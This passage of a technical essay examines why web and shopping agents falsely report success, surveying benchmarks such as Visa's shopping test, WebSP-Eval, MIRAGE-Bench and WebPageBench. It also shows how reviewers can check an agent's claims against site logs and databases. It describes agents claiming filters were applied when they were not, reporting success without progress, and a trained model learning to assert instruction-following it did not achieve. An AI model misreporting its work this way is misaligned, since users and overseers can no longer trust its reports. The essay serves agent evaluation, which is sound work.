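In a more recent shopping test that counts purchases, the payments company Visa (2026) gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 scenarios with three attempts at each, for a total of 990 runs. The models passed 57.2% of the runs, with individual models ranging from 28.9% to 82.2%. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents from Google and Meta shared the top score, while the best Claude agent passed 76% and an OpenAI agent in sixth place passed 64%. 蘇 (2026), covering the test's launch in Taiwan a week later in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, gives the overall pass rate as 56.6%.

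In Visa's runs, 54% of the failures still ended in a purchase, or about 23% of all runs. An agent that buys a television for someone implies that the television meets their requirements, so these purchases could be read as false claims of satisfaction.

Visa's figures do not show how many purchases violated a condition that the model had been told. The customer in the test was another AI agent with a list of requirements, such as Dolby Vision or a 30-day return window, and Roberts explains that it volunteered only some of them. To pass, a model had to draw out every requirement and then make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing. A model failed if it bought a suitable television without asking enough questions. It also failed if it bought an unsuitable one because it never learned of a requirement, even though it may have said nothing false about the requirements it knew. Visa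 does not report these two kinds of failure separately.

One successful run is little proof that an agent will succeed again. Only 34.2% of model-scenario pairs passed on all three attempts, and models often failed scenarios they had already passed. A user who finds an agent's first purchase correct still has reason to check the next one.

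## Why the claim and the page disagree

In the used-hybrid example, the agent reported that all the filters were applied although it had never pressed Apply. This could have happened in several ways. The agent may have assumed that typing a price was enough. Its screenshot may have cut off the row of filter labels, where the price was missing. It may have treated its own earlier note, such as "price entered", as proof that the filter was on. Or it may have checked nothing and written a typical closing sentence. The user would see the same reply in all four cases, but a fix for one may not help with the others.

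*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) uses the example of a payment form to distinguish hallucinations from planning errors. The user tells the agent to click "Submit", but the form's buttons are labelled "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a Submit button has a false belief about the page, which the paper calls a hallucination. An agent that sees the buttons correctly but clicks the wrong one has made a planning error. *HalluClear* (2026) sorts the errors of agents that operate graphical interfaces into misreadings of the screen and faults of reasoning, but notes that its subtypes frequently occur together.

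The best way to separate the causes is to change one thing about a run and keep everything else the same. Most experiments of this kind use account settings, file systems or simulated houses, so applying their results to filters in online shops takes some extrapolation.

### A control that did not do what the agent intended

Toggles, the switches that turn a setting on or off, often cause web agents to fail. *WebSP-Eval*, a 2026 benchmark by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, had eight models change privacy and security settings on 28 live websites, for example by turning off marketing cookies. Of the 200 test cases, 98 involve a toggle. The toggle directly caused a failure in more than 45% of those cases for four of the eight models: Gemini 2.5 Pro (46%), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 (50% each) and the open model Gemma 3 27B (65%). The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, failed because of the toggle in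 18%. Links were much easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed because of a link in only 16 of the 172 cases that had one.

These figures are approximate. A language model attributed each failure to an element by reading a judge model's explanation, and the researchers checked only a sample. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the successes and the toggle failures add up to 101, which is more than the number of cases. Runs that timed out don't count against any element, which makes models that often timed out, such as GPT-5-mini, look better than they are.

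A toggle is harder for an agent to use than a link because the right action depends on the toggle's current state. Clicking a switch that is already off turns it on. Ramesh and colleagues ran 62 tasks twice with the same instructions, once with the settings on at the start and once with them off. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 22 tasks in both versions, 19 only when the settings started on, and 8 only when they started off. Most of the instructions asked the agent to turn settings off, so it did worse when the settings were usually already correct, probably because it clicked anyway. Four other models showed the same tendency, but Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 47 tasks in both versions, did not. A shopping agent could make this mistake on a site where "in stock only" is on by default, removing the filter by clicking the switch to apply it.

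A setting can also look right on the screen when the site has not saved it. On the gaming platform Steam, Gemini 3 Pro correctly switched off two communication settings but never scrolled to the "Save Changes" button. This mistake is much like typing a price without pressing Apply.

Sometimes the agent picks the right action and it still has no effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can happen because the page loads slowly, the click lands on the edge of an element where it does nothing, or the model writes 113 when the element to click is numbered a113.

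The agents in the settings study often failed to notice such errors. Ramesh and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and reported counts for 288. In 94, the agent set a control, such as a toggle, to the opposite of what the task required. In 135, it mistook its own actions for a successful completion. Seventy-six runs had both problems, so an agent that set a control the wrong way usually continued as if it had succeeded. The two researchers who read the runs worked on separate ones, so their agreement can't be measured.

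A tester could isolate the effect of the filter control by building two versions of one shopping page, one that applies a price as soon as the agent types it and one that waits for the agent to click Apply. If the same agent reported an active price filter equally often on both, the control would explain why the report is false on the second page, but not why the agent made it. An agent that checked the results would have noticed that the filter wasn't active.

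### Evidence that was missing, old or hard to read

Checking helps only if the observation contains the evidence. If the filter labels are outside the screenshot and nothing else shows whether the filter was applied, an accurate reply would state that the agent could not confirm it. Recent models are not good at reporting this.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with tests in which a program tracks the true state of a small world and controls how much of it the model sees. In one group of tests, models answered questions about a long record of commands and output from a Linux computer. GPT-5.5 got 0.9% of the questions wrong when the answer appeared directly in the text, and 23.1% wrong when the questions tested whether it would say that the record was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.6 got 9.5% and 39.4% wrong, respectively. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On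 the second type of question, GPT-5.5 did best at its "high" reasoning setting, but its low, medium and highest settings all did worse than no reasoning.

If web agents behave similarly, unsupported claims will be harder to eliminate than contradicted ones, because reading the page more carefully does not help when the page lacks the answer.

The format of the observation also affects how often models make errors. Liu and colleagues presented a simple world of rooms and objects either as a list or as a map drawn in text characters. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 1.1% with the list to 3.1% with the map, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 15.4% to 29.0%. Screenshots of toggles may cause similar problems, since a switch may show its state only by colour or position. In the settings study, the automatic judge misgraded one run because it failed to identify which colour of a cookie switch meant "on".

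An observation can also be out of date. If the harness takes a screenshot before the new results have loaded, the agent sees the old list, just as it would if its click had failed. If it clicks again, it may turn off a filter that was working.

A tester can isolate these problems by changing only what the agent sees. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses this design for agents that call software tools. The task and the sequence of steps stay the same, but the tool returns accurate, misleading or no useful information. Agents that kept receiving misleading information could do worse than agents that got no useful information and had to rely on their own knowledge.

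To test a claim about a price filter, researchers could give one copy of the agent the usual screenshot and another a full-page image taken after the results have loaded. If only the second copy reports that the filter is missing, the usual screenshot caused the first copy's error. This test would isolate the cause better than the comparison of harnesses in WebPageBench.

### Evidence the agent had but did not use

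Missing evidence can't explain every case. When an agent sent Mark's message to Mike, in the example from the first section, the page text still showed Mike's chat. Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIRAGE-Bench, around moments like this. It counts an action as a hallucination if the action is unfaithful to one of three things:

- the user's instructions, for example because the agent pursues a goal the user never set;
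- the history of the run, for example because the agent repeats a step it has already completed;
- the current observation, for example because the agent clicks a button that does not exist.

To give every model the same test, the researchers freeze a run just before a likely mistake. They let agents work in simulated offices, websites and other software, and save everything the model would see at that point. They keep only the moments where this material contains enough evidence for a correct decision. Each model then receives the saved moment and chooses one next action.

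A judge model, o4-mini, scores that action together with the agent's reasoning. It gives 2 points if the agent recognises the problem and responds properly, and 0 if the agent carries on as though nothing were wrong. It gives 1 point for behaviour in between, such as scrolling further to look for a field that does not exist. The hallucination rate is the share of actions that score 0.

Two of the benchmark's six situations resemble a failed filter. In one, an *unexpected transition*, an action does not change the page as it should. For the chat tests, Zhang and colleagues found steps where an agent switched from one colleague's chat to another's. They then replaced the page after the switch with a copy of the page before it. The agent's history therefore included a click on the new colleague's name, but the page it saw still showed the old chat.

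A goal is *unachievable* when the user asks for something the page does not offer. One task was to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a column name that a program had made up from random words. An agent running GPT-4o opened the list of available columns, selected "Company" and continued, although it could have reported that the task was infeasible. A shopping agent might likewise choose the closest available filter and report that it had applied the one the user wanted.

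| Model | Hallucination rate, unexpected transition | Hallucination rate, unachievable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o did not hallucinate in the tests with distracting pop-ups, so its high rates here do not reflect a general inability to read a page. The rates are rough, because the judge's scores matched human scores in only about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. They also do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues looked for moments when mistakes were likely. All four models are now out of date, and the closest tests of newer ones, such as *HalluWorld* and *WebSP-Eval*, use different tasks.

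Each saved moment in the benchmark included the necessary evidence, so missing evidence was not the cause. The benchmark doesn't show why the agents disregarded that evidence. They may have relied on something they had written earlier.

### A statement of intent that the agent later reads as fact

In one of the chat tests, the agent clicked on a colleague's name, but the page did not change. It then reasoned that "we should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie" and wrote a message to Huang Jie. The agent had expected the click to work and treated that expectation as fact. Such expectations stay in the agent's history alongside its records of attempted actions.

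Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested the influence of such notes directly, though with two small open models and files instead of web pages. The agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages indicated that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work out its current state from the history. In the critical cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later message meant that it was now locked.

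When the models acted without reasoning first, old notes could mislead them. Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 of 75 when the researchers had removed them, though the message about the change was present in both conditions. When it had its notes but reasoned again before acting, it made this mistake in 21 cases. Qwen3.5-9B made it in 17 cases with its notes and without reasoning again.

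Fresh reasoning helps only if it is correct. In another experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning that a model had written for a slightly different history, in which one lock had the opposite state. The agent followed this reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. The price filter error is more like this case than like the outdated notes, because "price entered, filters done" was wrong from the moment the agent wrote it.

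A long history might confuse an agent regardless of its content, so a good test also needs harmless notes of the same length. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) makes that comparison with a very small model (1.7 billion parameters). Thirty-two copies of an outdated conclusion lowered the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with a prompt without it. Neutral notes of the same length raised accuracy by 33 points, so the harm came from the content of the notes rather than their length.

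Some apparent failures of this kind are partly excusable. In an example from *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a model chose Room A because of an old note, although the authoritative calendar listed Room B. But the note had the later date, so a person might have made the same choice.

Larger and newer models also trust written statements too much. Liu and colleagues found that models often believed notices in a simulated world over what they could observe there. Even an accurate notice could lead to more errors. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with a correct notice board and 28.4% of the time without it.

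*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes the commands available to an agent during a task and counts how often the agent tries one that no longer works. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Persistent memory usually reduced the number, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 2.38 to 2.76.

The cleanest test of whether a web agent's note contributes to its false claim would start from a state saved just before the final reply. The page and the list of actions would stay the same, and only the note would change. One version would read "price entered, filters done", another "price typed, not yet applied", and a third would be a neutral sentence of the same length. If the agent's claim changes with the note, the note is a cause of the error.

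Some of the agent's earlier reasoning is useful, so deleting all of it would be too crude. In an experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), doing so lowered one performance score from 0.872 to 0.675.

### Success as the default way to stop

An agent might also report success without having formed any belief about the page. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied false reports by 20 models doing tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agents saw only a first-person camera view and were not told whether an action had worked. They had to end each run with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house.

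Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its runs with a false report, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 65–88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. The agent may have misjudged the state of the house, or it may have used the report as a default way to end the run. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these explanations.

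A second set of runs tested whether agents would report more accurately if they knew that an action had failed. In these runs, the agents learned when an object was too far away or something blocked their path. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer false reports, and the share of its runs that ended with the task done and correctly reported rose by 13.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its share of completed and correctly reported runs rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its runs ended with no report. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points. Unnoticed failures of individual actions therefore explain some of the false reports, but far from all.

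To separate misjudgment from a default exit, a tester could ask the agent about the page's state just before it has to report, for example "Is a price filter active?" If the agent answers no and then claims that the filter is on, it has not simply misjudged the page. However, the question might itself prompt the agent to check. Mouseli and Moayedi found that their models' answers about a file and their actions on it depended on different parts of the prompt, so a correct answer does not prove that the agent uses that information when it acts. A second test would add a neutral way to stop, such as "I have done what I can". If false claims of success become rarer with this option, some of them were probably default exits.

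A small experiment with browser agents suggests that false claims also depend on how visible the failure is. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted four simple tasks 20 times each. In these 160 runs, neither model reported a failure, although 91 runs ended in a false report of success. The experimenter then deleted the site's cookies partway through a login task, which ended the session and brought back the login page. Mistral Small reported this honestly in 18 of 20 runs.

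The contrast is striking, but differences between the tasks, rather than visibility, could explain some of it. Without the disruption, both models passed the login task reliably, so all the false reports came from other tasks. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a similar contrast from Zhu and colleagues, who found that agents' recovery was 37% lower after implicit failures than after explicit errors. A better test for filters would use one task and one failure, such as a price limit that the site has dropped, and vary only whether the page shows a notice about it.

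The login experiment also produced an error that none of these explanations fits well. In 34 of 89 runs, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, logged in and then clicked the "Logout" link. In one of these runs, it had just correctly identified that link as a sign that it was logged in. Its final report then cited the "Login" link as proof of success. After the experimenter added three links above "Logout", the error did not occur in any of 26 further runs. One person ran the whole experiment, and the provider has since withdrawn the Llama model, so this part would be hard to repeat.

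### Whether training favours complete-sounding reports

Zhang and colleagues suggest a more basic cause, which is that developers train the underlying models for open-ended conversation. They think this training encourages speculative answers, so agents invent missing buttons and assume that actions have worked. This is a conjecture, since MIRAGE-Bench compares finished models and does not vary their training. Another plausible cause is that people who rate replies during training prefer "all filters applied" to an account full of gaps, but that is a conjecture too.

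Comparisons of closely related models provide some indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B, one of which reasons at length before acting. The reasoning version reached the required state in fewer runs (30.7% against 39.2%), but in more runs it both reached that state and reported it correctly (26.4% against 18.9%). This difference could come from training or from the extra computation during the run.

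Researchers could directly test whether rewards cause false claims by training two copies of one model on the same tasks. Graders would reward one copy for replies that sound complete, and the other only for claims that the record supports. The researchers would then run both copies on the same frozen pages. If the first copy made more false claims despite completing just as many tasks, the difference in rewards would be the cause. Researchers outside the large AI companies could run this test on open models.

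### Finding the cause in a single run

All these tests compare many runs, but a reviewer often has only one. For a single run, *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right.

A reviewer would have to apply this definition to each claim separately. In the used-hybrid run, the claim about the filters went wrong when the agent moved on without pressing Apply, and the "cheapest" claim went wrong when the agent stopped reading after page one.

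Finding the step that caused an error is difficult even with the full record. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases, and the best of 13 models found it in 41.1%. On tool-use errors, which include omitting a necessary action, five leading commercial models averaged 11.6%, not much better than the 7.2% expected from random guessing. The cases were deliberately hard, since the benchmark excludes every run on which four screening models fully agreed. But a missing click on Apply would probably count as a tool-use error, so a reviewer should not rely on a model's explanation of where such a run went wrong.

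## Turning the instruction into conditions that can be checked

Before opening the record of a run, a reviewer should break the user's instruction into a list of *conditions*, each a single requirement that evidence can show to be met or unmet. Benchmark papers usually call such a list a rubric and its entries criteria. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their verifier's gains in agreement with human graders to better rubrics, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

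### Why the list comes before the run

In early versions of that verifier, a language model wrote the criteria and scored the run in a single step. It tended to write criteria that were lenient enough for the agent to satisfy or that matched what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having the model write the criteria from the task alone. A human reviewer who has just watched an agent set the fuel, year and distance filters could easily make the same mistake, writing conditions for those three and forgetting the price.

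Comparing several runs to find the conditions can still miss some of them. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) study programs that score replies to train language models. They warn that criteria drawn from a set of replies can miss requirements that all the replies satisfy or all violate. If five agents all ignore the distance limit, comparing their runs won't show that distance needs to be checked.

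However, the instruction is not always enough. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that wrote criteria from task descriptions alone, including for tau2-bench, the set of simulated customer-service conversations. In many of those tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, but the criteria rewarded it for complying. So the reviewer also needs any standing rules the agent was under, such as a spending limit or refund policy. These rules existed before the run, so reading them does not bias the list.

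### Rules for writing conditions

*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, splits each task according to three principles: each part covers one kind of constraint, the parts together cover the whole request, and every part can be traced back to the request. The resulting lists of conditions are usually short. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers work in banking, consulting and law, averages about four criteria per task, and *WebPageBench* averages 3.4 conditions. The experts who wrote the *APEX-Agents* criteria also prepared a correct output for each task and graded it against those criteria. A reviewer can do a quick version of this by imagining a perfect run and checking that it would pass.

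A *phantom criterion* is a requirement that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. An older rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The run failed with 5 out of 9 points under that rubric, but passed with 5 out of 6 when the phantom criteria were removed. In the used-car search, low mileage and a clean accident history would be phantom criteria, even if they are sensible.

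A condition can also test something related to the request instead of the request itself. Rosset and colleagues let an AI research agent refine their verifier, and one rule it added was that a criterion must test the exact concept in the task. The number of people who work remotely, for example, is not the same as the number of remote job postings. By the same rule, if the user wants a car that costs $20,000 or less, the condition should test the car's price rather than whether the price filter is on.

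*Cascading criteria* penalize one mistake several times. Rosset and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. Their verifier deducted points for that choice but not for the next step, looking up Timberlake's net worth. Scoring the steps independently shows where the run went wrong, but the final answer still counts as wrong.

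*Conditional criteria* apply only in some circumstances, as in "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic". One task was to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or report that no flights were available. The seat price was worth 4 of the 13 points. If there had been no direct flights, a perfect run could have earned only 9 of 13, or 69%, below the 80% that Rosset and colleagues count as a success. They therefore leave the seat price's 4 points out of the total when there are no direct flights.

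The reviewer also needs evidence of whether a conditional requirement applies, because that depends on what is on the site. An agent that reports "no organic blueberries" after one misspelled search has not shown that the fallback applies. Many searches also have an unstated fallback, which is to tell the user if nothing qualifies. Xue and colleagues tell their judge to pass a run that finds no match if the agent searched correctly.

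Ranges need exact ends. "From 2018 to 2021" becomes "the model year is 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021", and the reviewer has to decide whether "under $20,000" includes a car at exactly $20,000. Xue and colleagues fail a filter of 2000–2014 when the user asked for cars made before 2015. One of their tasks is to list used Audis made before 2015 with the lowest price first, and that filter would leave out the oldest cars, which are likely to be among the cheapest. Rosset and colleagues would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 in its reply, but that tolerance applies to how the agent reports a number and would not make a $20,050 car acceptable.

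A condition with a superlative such as "cheapest" or "highest-rated" needs to state which items are being compared. *WebGym* (2026), a collection of training tasks for web agents, includes a request for the highest-rated mover in Honolulu who can move a vehicle and large appliances and offers virtual discussions. The task's rubric lists "mover is highest-rated" as one fact and the mover's services as others. It is unclear whether the mover must have the highest rating among all movers in Honolulu or only among those who offer these services. If the top-rated mover in the city does not move vehicles, no company can satisfy both the first reading and the rest of the rubric. A clearer condition would be "no mover in Honolulu on Yelp that offers all these services has a higher rating".

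### Whether the agent must use the site's filters

Suppose the agent in the used-hybrid search had set the fuel, years and distance filters and sorted the cars by price, lowest first. It typed the price limit but never pressed Apply, then replied with only the $17,250 car at the top of the list. The missing price filter made no difference, because the cheapest car comes first with or without a price limit.

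Xue and colleagues' judge should fail this run, since it is instructed to count an unconfirmed filter as a failure. Rosset and colleagues would reach a different result because they score the outcome separately from how well the agent worked. The outcome score depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and this user has the right car. The run could count as a success and still lose process points, because "not using available filters" is on their list of avoidable mistakes.

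There are good reasons to require the filter. A working filter covers every item on the site, including those the agent never looked at. For some requests, the user wants the filtered list itself. One of Xue and colleagues' tasks is "Show me the list of Men's Blazers, Black, Size M on uniqlo", and an agent that opens one suitable blazer has not done it. Xue and colleagues also wanted to measure how well agents navigate websites, and their judge relies mostly on the state of the page because it does not read the agent's reply.

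On the other hand, the user in the used-car search asked for a car and said nothing about filters, so a requirement to use them is arguably a phantom criterion. Xue and colleagues' instructions to their judge are in tension on this point. When the judge lists the key points of a task, it must not "infer or add any unstated elements", but words such as "cheapest" "must go through the sort function". The prompt for Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on live sites, makes an exception for pages that already display every item, but the general-purpose version does not. A reviewer who reused that version could fail an agent for reading all six postings on a small jobs page instead of sorting them.

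An agent can also reach the right page and still give the wrong answer. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, test navigation separately from complete tasks in which the agent must also extract information. They conclude that success at navigation does not adequately predict how useful an agent is in practice.

*Back to Basics* accepts any route that leads to the same end state, unless the instruction names a route or control, as in "using the date filter". For example, the agent may open a category page instead of using a category menu, but only if the page shows the same records. With a price slider, the agent may type the number into a linked box instead of dragging, and the value only has to be as close as the slider's steps allow.

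Using a filter should be a condition only if the user names a control or asks for a filtered list, and the condition should then specify the filter's exact range. If the user asks for one item, the conditions should describe the item, and applying a filter is one way to show that the item meets them. A superlative such as "cheapest" requires evidence about the whole set, so an agent that neither sorts nor filters has to read every result. Someone comparing agents' navigation skills might reasonably require filters for every request, but should not report the resulting failures as wrong answers.

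### Five conditions for the used hybrid

The instruction in the used-hybrid search asks for one car and names no control, so all five conditions concern the car. Each receives one of three verdicts:

- *met*, if the evidence confirms the condition;
- *not met*, if the evidence refutes it;
- *not shown*, if the evidence does neither.

The table applies the conditions to the $18,900 car that the agent chose in the original example, using only the record of the run. The last column lists the agent's related claims.

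| Condition | Acceptable evidence | Verdict | Agent's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is a hybrid | Fuel type in the car's listing | Met | Fuel filter applied: true |
| Its model year is 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 | Year in the listing | Met | Years filter applied: true |
| Its advertised price is $20,000 or less | Price in the listing | Met | Price filter applied: contradicted |
| It is within 50 miles of the user | Distance in the listing, with the user's location set on the site | Met | Distance filter applied: true |
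| No car on the site that meets the other four conditions costs less | Results limited by fuel, years and distance and sorted by lowest price, or every page of those results | Not shown | Cheapest match: unsupported |

Two of these conditions require interpretation. "Advertised price" excludes delivery because the user didn't mention it. A site measures distance from the location it has on file, so "32 miles away" is unreliable if the site has the wrong postcode.

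The wording of the last condition keeps some mistakes from being counted twice. If the agent had chosen a $15,000 petrol car, the car would have failed the hybrid condition but not the last one, because no qualifying car costs less than $15,000. If the last condition had been "The car is the cheapest qualifying hybrid", the car would have failed both. Some overlap remains, because a car that costs more than $20,000 fails both price conditions whenever any car on the site qualifies.

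"Not shown" describes the evidence, so the verdict can change when the reviewer looks further. When the reviewer opens page two and finds the $17,250 car, the verdict becomes "not met". The reviewer should note where the new evidence came from, because the agent never saw that page. The reviewer should also check soon after the run, because a cheaper car found a week later may not have been for sale at the time.

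Some graders use only two verdicts. Liu and Wang score a mandatory requirement as 0 whether it was violated or the evidence is insufficient. This prevents an unproven requirement from passing, but hides the difference between an agent that chose the wrong car and one that didn't check thoroughly enough. When a reviewer needs a single answer, a run should pass only if every active condition is met. *WebPageBench* is equally strict and gives 0 to a train booking that meets six of seven conditions but has the wrong fare type. It keeps the verdict on each condition so that a developer can see which ones failed.

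### Listing the agent's claims separately

The claims in the agent's reply need their own list, separate from the conditions in the instruction. "All filters are applied" makes four claims, three of which are true. The claim about the price filter is false, even though the car costs less than $20,000 and so meets the price condition. A reviewer who checks only the car would miss this false claim. If the reviewer checks only the claim, they might wrongly conclude that the car is too expensive.

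*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that these errors can occur independently. The researchers tested agents that search the web and write reports, splitting each user's request into its requirements and each agent's output into single claims. OpenAI's agent neglected only 4% of the requirements, the lowest share of the five agents with a score, but fabricated 15% of its claims, the second-highest share of six. Salesforce's agent neglected 28% of the requirements and fabricated 11% of its claims. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause such errors.

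An agent's claim that it met a condition should never count as evidence that it did. Liu and Wang trained language models by reinforcement learning, using several scoring models. One scoring model compared replies in pairs and was the most accurate of its kind at picking the reply that people preferred. The language model trained with it learned to say that it had followed its instructions, but it scored lower on IFEval, a test of instruction following, than it had before training.

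The record of a run can keep the two lists side by side. For the used-hybrid search, the entry would be "four conditions met, one not shown; one claim contradicted, one unsupported". If the agent instead read both pages and found the right car but still misreported the price filter, the entry would be "five conditions met; one claim contradicted". A single pass-or-fail grade would hide part of that result. Rosset and colleagues, for instance, generally fail a run if the screenshots contradict a claim, and a "fail" alone would not show that the agent had found the right car.

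## Checking the conditions against the site's own records

A program can test many conditions without a judge model by comparing the value each condition requires with the value the website recorded. The result depends on the quality of the website's record, not on the agent's account of the run.

### Six kinds of record

For a search filter, the strongest evidence is an *event log*, the site's own record of what it registered, such as a price filter set to $20,000. The log can still mislead if the site records a value before the filter is applied. In the used-hybrid run, a site that logs every change to the price box would record 20,000, although the agent never pressed Apply. The check has to use the event that follows Apply.

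*Server requests* are the messages a browser sends to the site, for example to fetch a new list of results. In the used-hybrid run, no request includes the price limit, so this check catches the error. A request that does include the limit proves that the browser requested filtered results, but not that the site returned them. Some of the imitation sites that Yin and colleagues built return stale data, and a reviewer would need to see the site's response to notice.

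*Database state* means the data the site has stored, such as orders and bookings. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Their program copies the database tables before and after each run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task lists the expected changes, and any other change fails the run, except changes to ignored fields such as timestamps. This catches an agent that books the right meeting but also deletes somebody else's.

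The database is better evidence of a purchase or booking than a request is, because it shows the result. It usually doesn't show whether a filter was applied, since a search doesn't change the shop's stored data. A reviewer who can query the stock can still find the cheapest qualifying car directly.

*Page-element state* is the content of a particular control or piece of text in the page's code. Following WebArena, an older benchmark with self-hosted websites, *WebChoreArena* (2025) reads designated elements after the agent has acted and compares them with the expected values. The choice of element can change the verdict. A check on the price box would pass the used-hybrid run because the box contains 20,000, but a check on the prices in the results would find the $23,400 car.

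The same benchmarks can compare the final web address with an expected one. If the address includes the other filters but no price limit, the price filter is probably off. But some sites apply filters without changing the address, so a missing parameter doesn't always mean the filter is off. The address can also include a filter that isn't applied, because an agent can type in a parameter that the site ignores.

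*Visible labels*, such as "Under $20,000" above the results, are the weakest of the six because a page can show a label before the server has responded. However, they may be all an ordinary user has.

An agent's own notes are not good evidence that it met the conditions. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review failed runs on 165 WebArena tasks. The reviewers preferred evidence from the state of the site and its records, then screenshots, then the results of actions and the final answer. They used the agent's notes only to work out what it was trying to do. In some failed runs, the agent reported high completion in its notes even though it had missed a click or left a form unsaved.

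### How WebPageBench decides whether a run passed

*WebPageBench* controls its six imitation sites, so it builds the logging into their pages. Each run has its own copy of the site and its own log. When the agent chooses a city or adds an item to the basket, the page logs an event with a name and parameters. For example, "basket_add" carries the item's identifier and the quantity. The log also includes clicks, key presses and scrolling, but the conditions refer only to 19 types of more meaningful event.

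In one task, the agent must find hotels in Zurich for two guests from 15 to 20 September. Four of the task's five conditions require events for the city, the arrival date, the departure date, and one room with two guests. The fifth requires an event showing that the page changed to the search results. An agent that filled in the form but never started the search would satisfy only the first four, much like the agent that typed a price and never pressed Apply.

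A condition names an event and the parameters it must have. The matching rules are simple:

- Text has to match exactly, unless the condition contains an asterisk, which stands for any text.
- A number can have to equal a value or satisfy a comparison, such as "at least 2".
- A condition normally holds if any event in the log matches it.
- For quantities, only the last event for the item counts. If an agent adds two units and then a third, it fails a condition that asks for two. A task can switch this rule off when the intermediate step is what it tests.
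- A task can group alternative conditions, in which case one of them is enough.

A run passes only if every condition or group holds. The events are the same whether the guest counter is a pop-up, a menu or a row of buttons, so a redesign does not break the check.

Two of these rules would cause problems for filters. Since any matching event is normally enough, an agent could set the price limit to $20,000, raise it to $25,000, and still satisfy a condition that requires $20,000. A filter condition should therefore use the last value, as the conditions for quantities do. The program also ignores order when it tests each condition, so a task can't require the agent to apply the filter before reading the results.

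An agent could in principle trigger the right events without understanding the task. The developers consider this unlikely when a condition specifies an exact item, date or fare, but they have not tested whether an agent could exploit the checks.

### Calculating overclaims and under-claims

WebPageBench stores the agent's completion signal separately from the result of the check. The two records together give four kinds of run. Here are the counts for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small agent that works from screenshots, calculated from its published rates over 152 tasks:

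| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared finished | 44 | 14 | 58 |
| Not declared finished | 7 | 87 | 94 |
| Total | 51 | 101 | 152 |

The runs that the agent declared finished include some that passed and some that failed. Subtracting the ones that passed leaves the overclaims:

*overclaim rate = share declared finished − share both declared finished and passed*

For UI-TARS this is (58 − 44) / 152, or 9.2%. An *under-claim* is a run that passed although the agent never declared it finished:

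*under-claim rate = share passed − share both declared finished and passed*

This is (51 − 44) / 152, or 4.6%.

The gap shown on the leaderboard is the overclaim rate minus the under-claim rate. For UI-TARS, this gap is only 4.6 points because its 7 under-claims offset half of its 14 overclaims.

As a share of the 58 runs that UI-TARS declared finished, the overclaims come to 24%.

### Running the checks on the used hybrid

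Suppose the used-car site kept an event log like WebPageBench's. The relevant part of the log for the used-hybrid run might look like this:

```
filter_applied   field=fuel       value=hybrid
filter_applied   field=year       min=2018  max=2021
filter_applied   field=distance   max=50
text_entered     field=price      value=20000
```

The five conditions from the previous section are about the car rather than the filters, so the program has to test them against the site's stock database. Each condition becomes a *predicate*, a test that returns true or false. In the table, "car" means the $18,900 car the agent chose.

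| Condition | Predicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | car.fuel = "hybrid" | True |
| Model year | 2018 ≤ car.year ≤ 2021 | True |
| Price | car.price ≤ 20000 | True |
| Distance | car.distance ≤ 50 | True |
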